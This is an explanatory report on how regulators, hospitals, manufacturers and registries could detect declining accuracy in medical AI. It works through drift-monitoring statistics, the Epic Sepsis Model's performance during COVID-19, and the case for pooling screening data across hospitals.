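For decades, regulators have approved some drugs early on condition that the company completes further trials. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024) supports conditional clearances for AI but acknowledges that many of these drug trials were never finished or failed to confirm a benefit. It argues that regulators could be stricter with radiology software that provides real-time feedback on its accuracy. That may work for a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, where doctors often know the answer the same day, but it would work less well for cancer screening, where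 the answer can take years.

A five-year deadline would also be slow. A fault that began at a random time between two reviews would last two and a half years on average before the next one, resulting in 1,250 extra missed cancers in the screening fleet. The delay would be longer if the manufacturer had collected its evidence for that review before the fault began.

The FDA would need more staff, too. Reviewing the 1,614 devices on its current list once every five years would mean about 320 reviews a year, nearly as many as the new AI devices it authorized in 2025. According to GAO, a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 prevented the agency from filling three extra positions for recall work. Small companies might also withdraw useful products because they could not afford the studies, especially for rare diseases, where it takes a long time to find enough patients.

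It would probably be better to start with devices whose errors are hard to see, such as screening tools, and to require results every year instead of one large study every five years. The FDA would also have to decide whether hospitals could keep using software they had already bought after its clearance lapsed. If they could, the deadline would do little for their patients. If they had to stop, the agency would come under heavy pressure to grant extensions, particularly for products that hundreds of hospitals use every day.

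## Can a single hospital detect a fault by monitoring for drift?

Adverse-event reports begin with a person who notices that something is wrong. A hospital can also look for problems before anyone suspects the model, by routinely monitoring the model's inputs, its outputs, and its accuracy against verified outcomes.

| What the hospital monitors | When the data arrive | Example in breast screening |
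|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same day | Women's ages, image brightness, scanner settings |
| Outputs | Same day | Share of exams the model flags |
| Accuracy | Days to years later | Share of confirmed cancers the model flagged |

Accuracy matters most to patients. A change in inputs or outputs may be harmless.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The usual method for inputs is a two-sample test, which estimates whether chance alone could explain the difference between two sets of data. Dolin and colleagues list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a general-purpose choice. It handles one measurement at a time. Suppose a hospital in the hypothetical screening fleet, which performs about 830 exams a month, wants to know whether the ages of its patients have changed:

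1. It takes *n* = 800 exams from a period when the model worked well and *m* = 800 from last month.
2. For every age, it calculates the share of women in each group who are that age or younger.
3. It finds the age at which the two shares differ most. That gap is *D*.
4. It compares *D* with 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*), a limit that chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. Here the limit is 0.068.

If 30% of the earlier women and 38% of last month's were under 55, *D* is at least 0.08, and the test signals a shift.

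A mammogram has millions of pixels, too many to test one by one, but a neural network can first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy, another of the tests Dolin and colleagues describe, can then compare sets of images on all of those numbers at once.

With a 5% limit, one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital that tested 20 inputs every month would run 240 tests a year and could expect 12 false alarms. It could set a stricter limit, but real shifts would take longer to detect. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical procedures that control false alarms across many tests together.

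### Counting what the model flags

For outputs, the simplest check is to compare the share of patients the model flags now with the share it flagged before:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of patients, and *p* is the share in both periods combined. Suppose the model flagged 480 of 9,600 exams last year (5%) and 60 of 800 last month (7.5%). Then *z* is 3.1, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 450 comparisons.

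This check can work within weeks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography system at the 12 British sites mentioned earlier, which belong to two screening services. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, well above the target. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The high rates led researchers to reset the system's threshold, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

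The system still ranked women with cancer above women without it as well as before, but its threshold was wrong for the new images. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.98, the same as on older mammograms. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A hospital would probably not detect the fault in the screening fleet by counting flags. The fault cuts the number of cancers the model flags at each hospital from 45 to 40 a year. If the model flags 500 exams a year at a hospital, most of them from healthy women, the fault lowers that total by five, while chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 22.

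### Keeping score against confirmed diagnoses

To detect that fault, the hospital has to compare the model's answers with later diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance that the hospital chooses in advance, so that trivial declines don't raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart does this case by case. It keeps a running score, *S*, which changes with each confirmed cancer:

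*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *wₜ*)

For a chart designed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, *w* is +6 if the model missed the cancer and −1 if it flagged it. These weights reflect how strongly each result indicates the fault. A miss is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, while a flag is only slightly less likely. The natural logarithms of these two ratios are 0.69 and −0.12, or roughly 6 to −1. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of correct flags can't offset the misses from a later decline.

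Suppose the hospital investigates when the score reaches 21. Here is an invented run of 13 cancers, with F for flagged and M for missed:

| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Result | F | M | F | F | F | M | F | M | F | F | M | F | M |
| Score | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 18 | 17 | 23 |

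Five misses in 13 is an unlucky run even for the faulty model, so an alarm would usually take longer. The limit of 21 gives these averages, compared with a lower limit of 14:

| Alarm limit | Time to detect the fault | Time between false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 | 23 cancers (6 months) | 99 cancers (2 years) |
| 21 | 39 cancers (9 months) | 283 cancers (5.7 years) |

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the same compromise for control charts in general, which should keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as possible. A hospital with only 50 cancers a year can't do both very well.

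The times in the table also assume that the hospital learns of each cancer immediately. It does learn quickly of cancers that the model missed but a radiologist caught, but it learns much later of those that both missed, and there can be many of them. Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1% after 39 months of follow-up. It would have been 91.3% if the researchers had counted only the cancers that screening found at the time. Fewer than one in ten of the system's misses were among these cancers, although some of the others were probably too small to see on the original images.

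### When an alert changes the outcome

The accuracy of some models is hard to measure because doctors act on the results and change what happens to patients. Suppose 150 patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a model flags 100 of them, a sensitivity of 67%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30. In the hospital's records, those 30 look like false alarms, and the model appears to have flagged 70 of 120 cases, a sensitivity of 58%.

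The distortion can also go the other way, because an alert can cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) defined sepsis as organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection, and counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and a patient whose organs are already failing for some other reason can then meet the definition.

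A hospital can avoid both problems by running a model silently, so that nobody acts on its results. It might do this before launch, or for a random sample of patients afterwards, but withholding alerts is hard to justify if they help. When the four health systems in that study adopted a new sepsis model, they kept the old one running in the background. This allowed a fair comparison of the two models on the same patients, although doctors were responding to the new model's alerts.

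### What happened to the Epic Sepsis Model during COVID-19?

Both of those models came from Epic Systems, a large American maker of electronic health records. Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, so the data included no COVID-19 patients.

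The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a researcher who studied the model at the University of Michigan, explained that the university's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 and that many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* used scores from four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between November 2019 and April 2020. The researchers lined up the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

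| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The first version of the model used fixed coefficients, so a change in the patients probably explains the rise. The pandemic was widespread, but its effect differed between hospitals. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more at the smaller ones.

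Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, and those patients tend to be healthier. If none of the 3,525 patients no longer in the count would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. But their absence can't explain the 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whose data more closely resembled sepsis.

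The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, which can't be inferred from the alert counts. Suppose 150 of the original 953 alerts (16%) were correct. The share would have risen to 22% if 300 of the later 1,363 were correct, but fallen to 7% if only 100 were. The rise in alerts would be the same in both cases. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, since hospitals had designed their response mainly for bacterial sepsis.

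Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization because nurses complained of too many alerts. A chart might have shown the change somewhat sooner. In the third week, the average hospital in the study had about 43 alerts a day, compared with the 27 expected at its old rate. A single day's count of 43 is more than three standard deviations above 27, though real counts vary more than this calculation assumes because the same patients often set off alerts several days in a row.

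### A weakness that was there from the start

The Epic Sepsis Model may never have worked well at Michigan. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations there, all before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Drift monitoring could not have detected this, because a monitor started on the day of installation would have used that performance as its baseline.

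Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Wong and colleagues add that the model used antibiotics as an input. That means it partly detects patients whose doctors already suspect an infection. A hospital therefore has to define the outcome before it can monitor accuracy, and hospitals that choose different definitions can't easily compare their results.

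Nobody could tell from Michigan's figure alone whether the model performed poorly only there or at other hospitals too. Other evaluations found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) compared nine hospitals to look for reasons for the variation. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, and the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

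So some of Michigan's poor result may have been due to local conditions. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of three characteristics that tend to occur together, and the data come entirely from the pandemic. Singh urged care in interpreting model evaluations based on such data.

Epic has since replaced the model with version 2, released in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version combines many decision trees instead of using one formula. Epic trains it on each hospital's own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis.

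Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Because both versions were tested on the same patients, this is better evidence of a weakness in version 1 that hospitals share than any one hospital's AUC. If difficult patients fully explained version 1's results, version 2 would have done just as badly. However, most of version 2's alerts are still false. It also gives no usable score in the first hour to patients without a blood count, so the study had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site.

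In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original, even though version 2 was better. No drift alarm would have prompted them to switch.

Local training also makes it harder to compare hospitals. One site needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another needed 37. A score of 20 therefore doesn't mean the same thing at every hospital, even though their models share a design and a supplier.

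### Do drift alarms indicate harm?

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether drift detectors respond to changes that matter in medical images. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their classifier looked for 14 conditions. One detector compared the images, another compared the classifier's outputs, and a third used both.

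The combined detector picked up the first COVID-19 wave, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the data as well as accuracy, because accuracy can hold steady while the patient population changes. But their result can also be read as a warning about false alarms, since the detector signaled a change that had little measurable effect on average performance. An average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them, though, and accuracy for individual conditions did change more in their other tests.

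Those tests changed the mix of patients artificially. The combined detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images it could detect a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A hospital in the screening fleet would need nearly five months to collect 4,000 exams.

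Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, had more success with smaller samples. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina and a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Their best method was to train a second model to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than guessing on unseen images, the two sets must differ. With about 1,000 images, this method detected the shift every time, whether it was in image quality or in how many patients had other illnesses. Some of the simulated shifts were extreme, though. In the ethnicity shift, every new image came from a single ethnic group.

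Their results also show that how easily a shift can be detected is only loosely related to how much harm it does. A shift in patients' sex was very hard to detect, requiring 30,000 training images for a detection rate of 79%, but the model's sensitivity was the same for men and women, so missing the shift would have done little harm. A shift toward patients with other illnesses was easy to detect, but sensitivity was higher in those patients (82%, compared with 58% in the rest), so an alarm would have correctly signaled a change while the model was catching more disease than before. A shift in patients' ethnicity could do real harm, since sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

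Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, tested this distinction on two chest X-ray models. They altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them. Alarms based on a model's internal representation of the images went off in 97% of cases, and alarms based on its outputs in 52%. As a control, they also altered the internal representation in a way that could not affect any output, so every patient would have received the same result. The internal alarm went off in all six of these trials, and the output alarm in none.

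However, whether output alarms are better depends on the kind of decline being monitored. The change in a model's average predicted probability best indicated whether its probabilities had become less accurate. But it predicted falls in AUC worse than assuming the average fall did, and a measure based on the internal representation predicted them best. The changes tested were artificial, and both models fell short of the quality standard that the researchers had set beforehand. Two other models that performed somewhat better gave the same result in the control test.

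A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check a model's accuracy, but a poor reason to switch the model off. After an alarm, a hospital could have radiologists reread a few hundred recent exams without seeing the model's answers. This would show fairly quickly whether the model had begun to disagree with them more often, though it would not reveal cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed.

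### A scanner upgrade that looked like a faulty model

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a drift alarm would have been useful. After a software upgrade to mammography machines, an AI reader flagged several times as many women as before. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The flagging rate fell again after the researchers reset the AI's threshold.

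This happened in a retrospective test on images from a Scottish screening service, so it affected no patients. The AI flagged between 8% and 13% of women in a given month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The human readers' recall rate barely changed. Engineers had upgraded four machines at different times, and the AI's rate jumped at each machine after its upgrade. This showed that the upgrade was the cause, because a fault in the AI would have affected all the machines on the same day.

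A hospital with only one machine would not have had that clue, but it could have run some stored exams through the AI again. If the answers had changed, the cause would be the AI or its settings; if not, it would be something about the new exams, such as the scanner or the patients. This test takes little work and needs no confirmed diagnoses, but it can't show whether other hospitals have the same problem.

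A fault caused by a scanner upgrade can look local even though the same upgrade may be happening at many hospitals. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024 and found between two and seven software versions in use on each model of machine. New versions evidently reach hospitals at different times. If one of them disrupted a widely used AI reader, each hospital would see a sudden change on a different date, soon after work on its own scanner, and would reasonably blame that scanner. The AI's manufacturer might get apparently unrelated complaints over a year or more.

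### How many hospitals monitor their models?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it after installation. In a national survey analyzed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025), 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after deployment, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% did not know.

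These figures probably overstate how many hospitals could detect drift. The survey put evaluation and monitoring in the same question, so a hospital that checked a model once, a month after launch, could answer yes. It also covered models for billing and scheduling. About half of the hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, but hospitals that do little monitoring may have been less willing to take part.

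Hospitals also differ in their capacity to monitor AI. Among hospitals in a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to evaluate their models for accuracy and bias. They have the fewest patients to test on and probably the fewest staff who could run a CUSUM chart. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that even at a large hospital, clinicians, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developer must work together to find the cause of an alarm.

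Four in five of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplies their electronic records, so many may expect that company to do the monitoring. However, Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools included a plan for surveillance after launch. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework for generative AI written mostly by Google employees, proposes that developers track drift while hospitals check that the tool is safe in their own clinical work. It also warns that monitoring across organizations may be limited because each holds its own data separately.

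## How much sooner would pooled data from many hospitals reveal a fault?

A hospital that sees 50 breast cancers a year has too little data to detect most declines in accuracy quickly, whatever statistical methods it uses. If the 100 hospitals in the hypothetical screening fleet combined their results, they would have data on 5,000 cancers a year.

### How many cancers does it take?

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. The analyst first chooses two error rates. If sensitivity is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm should be only 1%. If it has fallen to 80%, the chance of detecting the fall, called the power of the test, should be 90%. The number of verified cancers needed is approximately

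*n* = { [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) }²

Here *p*₀ is the old sensitivity (0.9) and *p*₁ the new one (0.8). The two *z* values come from the normal distribution: 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate and 1.28 for 90% power. The test is one-sided because only a fall in sensitivity should raise an alarm. The result is

*n* = [(2.33 × 0.3 + 1.28 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 147.

Out of 147 cancers, the working model would miss about 15 and the faulty one about 29. The analyst would raise the alarm at 24 or more misses. One hospital needs nearly three years to collect 147 cancers, while the fleet needs about eleven days of exams.

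The cumulative-sum chart described earlier detected the same fault after 39 cancers on average, compared with 147 for the fixed test, but it gave each hospital a false alarm every 5.7 years. If all 100 hospitals ran their own charts, they would have about 18 false alarms a year in total. A single chart for the whole fleet would need a higher limit to keep false alarms to one every 5.7 years. With that limit, it would detect the fault after about 135 cancers on average, so it would take about as long as the fixed test.

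The formula also assumes that the analyst already knows the old sensitivity. A hospital that had to estimate it from its own records would need about 330 cancers from before the fault and another 330 from after it, a total of 13 years of data. The fleet could collect both sets in seven weeks.

Pooling makes an even bigger difference for small declines and for declines limited to small groups of patients, which a hospital working alone has practically no chance of detecting. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,100 cancers, which is 62 years of data for one hospital and seven and a half months for the fleet. If the fall to 80% affected only a type of tumor that makes up a tenth of cancers, one hospital would need 29 years to detect it and the fleet would need three and a half months.

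### What pooling cannot shorten

Performing enough exams takes eleven days. The analyst still has to wait to learn which of the women had cancer, and that wait is as long for 100 hospitals as for one.

| Hospitals pooling data | Time to perform enough exams | Time to detection if diagnoses take a year | Extra misses across the fleet by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 1,970 |
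| 10 | 3.5 months | 1.3 years | 647 |
| 100 | 11 days | 1 year | 515 |

If the diagnoses take two years, each figure in the last column rises by 500.

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten hospitals. Adding the other 90 saves only about three months, because with ten, most of the delay is already the wait for diagnoses. A registry could therefore help find a large shared fault long before it covered the whole country, if its members were reasonably typical of the fleet. It would need many more members to find small declines or problems with rare tumors.

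An analyst could shorten the wait by using only the cancers that radiologists find at screening, since a biopsy usually confirms these within weeks. Suppose radiologists read the exams without seeing the model's answers and find 80% of the cancers (an invented figure). The fleet would then have 4,000 quickly confirmed cancers a year and could collect 147 in about 13 days. The analyst would check how many of those 147 the model had also flagged, and might detect the fault within two months.

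This shortcut measures the model only on cancers that people can see, and most of the misses in the British test of Google's system were found later. If a fault mainly affected subtle tumors that radiologists also overlook, the shortcut could produce normal results. An analyst would still need to repeat the analysis when the later diagnoses arrived.

### What happens when analysts keep checking?

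A 1% false-alarm rate applies to each test. If the fleet tested a new batch of 147 cancers every eleven days, it would run 34 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99³⁴, or 29%. An alarm that affects 100 hospitals is expensive to investigate, and after two or three false ones, people may stop taking alarms seriously.

The simplest correction is to divide the 1% among all the year's tests. Each test must then be stricter, which requires a larger batch, so the 1% is divided among fewer tests. Accounting for this gives about 228 cancers per batch and 22 tests a year. Each batch takes 17 days instead of 11, a small delay compared with the months the diagnoses take.

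However, a fault will usually begin partway through a batch, and the good results from before it will dilute the bad ones, so detection may have to wait for the next full batch. A running chart avoids this delay because it updates with every cancer. Dolin and colleagues also recommend active labeling, in which analysts choose the most informative cases to verify. In the screening fleet, radiologists might reread exams on which the model was nearly undecided. The analyst would have to allow for that selection when estimating sensitivity, because the model will make more errors on these exams than on average.

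### Is the fault shared or local?

Once the pooled figures show a decline, someone has to find out whether it affects every hospital. A common approach is to divide each hospital's miss rate into parts:

*mᵢ* = *b* + *c* + *sᵢ* + chance

Here *mᵢ* is the share of cancers the model misses at hospital *i*, *b* is the fleet's miss rate before the decline, *c* is the change that all hospitals share, and *sᵢ* is how much hospital *i* differs from the rest. Statisticians usually fit the same kind of model to the logarithm of the odds of a miss, which keeps the predicted rate between 0 and 100%.

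The fleet's average gives an estimate of *c*, and the spread between hospitals shows how large the site parts are. Some spread is due to chance, because each hospital has only 50 cancers a year. The analyst subtracts the chance variance from the observed variance, and the remainder is the variance of the site parts. Two invented situations with the same average show the difference:

| After one year | All hospitals decline | A quarter of hospitals decline |
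|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80% at all 100 | 50% at 25, 90% at 75 |
| Fleet average | 80% | 80% |
| Spread expected from chance (standard deviation) | 5.7 points | 5.1 points |
| Spread the analyst would see | 5.7 points | 18 points |

In the second situation, the analyst next looks for what the 25 hospitals have in common. If they all run the same scanner software or the same version of the model, the fault is neither fleet-wide nor truly local. The analyst can add a term to the equation for each scanner type and software version. Aligning the data by each hospital's upgrade date also helps. In the British mammography upgrade, the AI's flagging rate jumped on a different date at each machine, so a chart by calendar month would have blurred the jumps together.

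The same model helps avoid unfair conclusions about single hospitals. Suppose the fleet misses 10% of cancers, the site parts have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and one hospital misses 10 of its 50 cancers, or 20%. With 50 cancers, chance alone gives a hospital's miss rate a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The best estimate weights the hospital's excess over the fleet rate by 3² / (3² + 4.2²), or about a third, so its true miss rate is probably closer to 13% than to 20%. The hospital deserves a closer look, but chance probably explains most of its excess.

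A large *c* does not prove that the software is at fault, because *c* includes the effect of anything that changed at every hospital, such as a pandemic or a new definition of the disease. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst needs a comparison on the same patients, such as another model running silently or radiologists rereading the exams. If the model has always been weak, *b* already includes the weakness and *c* is zero.

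### How an average can hide a local fault

Pooling can also make a fault harder to see. Suppose sensitivity falls to 50% at one hospital, perhaps because of a bad scanner setting, and stays at 90% at the other 99. The hospital misses 20 extra cancers a year, but the fleet's average falls only from 90% to 89.6%. With the same error rates as before, a test would need about 74,000 cancers, or 15 years, to detect the fault in the pooled data, but only 14 cancers, or about three and a half months, in that hospital's own data.

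So a pooled system should test each hospital's results separately as well as together. The extra tests produce more false alarms. With 100 hospitals and a 1% false-alarm rate per test, each round of separate tests produces one false alarm on average.

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared central and site-level monitoring in a simulation. They used a model that predicts from MRI scans whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumor. The test data covered 300 patients from four sources, which the researchers treated as four hospitals. To imitate drift, they replaced stretches of the model's outputs with random values. One monitor per site checked that site's outputs for changes with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, while a central monitor applied the same test to the pooled outputs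 of all four. The researchers varied how strong the drift was, how long it lasted and how many results each monitor examined at a time.

They scored the monitors with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with sensitivity (here, the share of drifted batches that set off an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A monitor whose alarms are always right but that catches only half the drift has an F1 of 67%, which is lower than the 75% average of its precision and recall.

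| Monitoring scheme | What it compares new outputs with | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Central | Development data from all sites | 91% | 55% | 67.1% |
| Site-level | The site's own development data | 75% | 86% | 77.4% |
| Site-level | A blend that shifts toward the site's data | 71% | 82% | 74.3% |
| Site-level | Development data from all sites | 63% | 90% | 72.3% |
| Site-level | The site's first live results | 76% | 66% | 68.5% |

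All four site-level schemes had a higher F1 than the central one, by 1.4 to 10.3 percentage points. These F1 figures are averages over many runs, so they differ slightly from F1 calculated from the average precision and sensitivity. The smallest gain is weak evidence of an improvement, because that scheme's F1 had a standard deviation of 37 points across runs.

The central monitor missed nearly half the drift, but 91% of its alarms were correct, compared with 75% for the best site-level scheme. F1 gives equal weight to catching drift and avoiding false alarms, but a hospital might not. If every alarm led to an expensive investigation, the central monitor could be the better choice for some faults.

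The best scheme needs development data from each site, which a hospital that buys a finished product usually can't supply. The blended scheme is more practical because it starts with data from all the sites and gradually gives more weight to the hospital's own results. It updates the comparison data only when it detects no drift, which should keep sudden faults out, but a slow decline that never set off the alarm might still be included.

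Rafael-Palou and colleagues also suggest scoring how widespread drift is by the share of sites whose monitors raise an alarm at the same time. They call this score severity, although it measures how many sites are affected and not harm to patients, and it can help show whether a fault is shared. Suppose each of the 100 hospitals in the screening fleet tested its first 25 verified cancers after the fault began, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Only about 22 would raise an alarm, because each has so little data, but that is far more than the one expected by chance. Pooling the hospitals' counts would still reveal the fault much sooner, because a count of alarms leaves out results that are slightly bad but don't trigger an alarm.

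The simulation did not test whether any of these monitors can find a fault that harms patients. It used no verified outcomes after the drift began, so it could not measure whether the model's accuracy had changed. The drift was artificial, one of the four sources supplied only 18 test patients, and the simulation did not include a bad update that reached every site at once. A central monitor should do best against such a fault, because no unaffected sites would dilute the signal.

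### Who could pool the data?

**Manufacturers** often have the most complete record of what their software did. A company that runs its model centrally has the inputs, outputs and version number for every exam, but it usually lacks the diagnoses, so it can learn little about sensitivity from its logs alone. If the screening model flags 5% of a million exams a year, the fault reduces the number of flags from 50,000 to 49,500, and the standard deviation from chance alone is about 218. Even with every hospital's logs, the company would need about two and a half years to detect the fault from the number of flags, and longer if the flag rate also varied for other reasons.

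An arrangement between a company and its customers could bring the logs and the diagnoses together. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that twelve American health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, which makes radiology AI. They intend to improve the safety, quality and speed of diagnosis, and to share what they learn about evidence and governance. Judging by the calculation above, twelve large systems would be enough to find a serious shared fault in a screening product. But Aidoc has an interest in how people interpret results about its software, so an outside analyst should be able to see them too.

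**Specialty registries** are more independent. The American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced one, Assess-AI, in 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, it compares the performance of a hospital's AI with national benchmarks and similar facilities, and records imaging equipment, scanning protocols and software versions. Investigators need these details to tell a bad update from a bad scanner setting, and adverse-event reports often lack them. According to ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*, the registry can also collect patients' demographics, which could help reveal faults that affect only some groups.

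The registry measures how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. A language model extracts the report's findings, and the hospital can review cases where they differ from the AI's. Results are available almost immediately because the comparison doesn't depend on later diagnoses.

But the agreement rate can understate a loss of accuracy. Suppose again that radiologists in the screening fleet find 80% of cancers without the model's help. Of the 500 extra cancers that the fault makes the model miss each year, radiologists would find 400, and the registry would record these as new disagreements. Radiologists would miss the other 100 too, so those cases would change from disagreements to agreements. Disagreements would therefore rise by only 300 in a million exams, or 0.03 percentage points. The registry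 would be much more likely to detect the fault if it separately analyzed exams in which the radiologist reported a suspicious finding.

The registry would also need to compare each product with its own past performance and with competing products, because comparing hospitals that use the same product can't reveal a fault they all share. Whenever it changes the language model that reads the reports, it should reprocess old reports with the new model, because the change alone could make every product appear to get better or worse on the same day.

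Assess-AI is also still small. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated Radiology Business article, reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were negotiating contracts or preparing to join. The data will be spread across many products, so it may take time for any one product to have enough users in the registry.

Independent organizations could work across specialties. ECRI, the patient-safety nonprofit, has a contract with the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management reported that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, disclosed the contract at a conference on November 18, 2026, but didn't give a timetable, a value or the names of any hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced it on December 3.

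Yesil (2026), a physician who writes about medical AI, gives more details in a short article, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. ECRI will form an advisory group of American hospitals, analyze 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only then, a full year of data won't be available until spring 2028.

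Yesil describes the project as a nationwide system for monitoring AI in real time, while Schabacker spoke more modestly of helping to develop a framework. These could be very different projects. A year-long study of a few products at volunteer hospitals would show whether such monitoring is practical, but it would not catch a bad update at a hospital or in a product outside the study.

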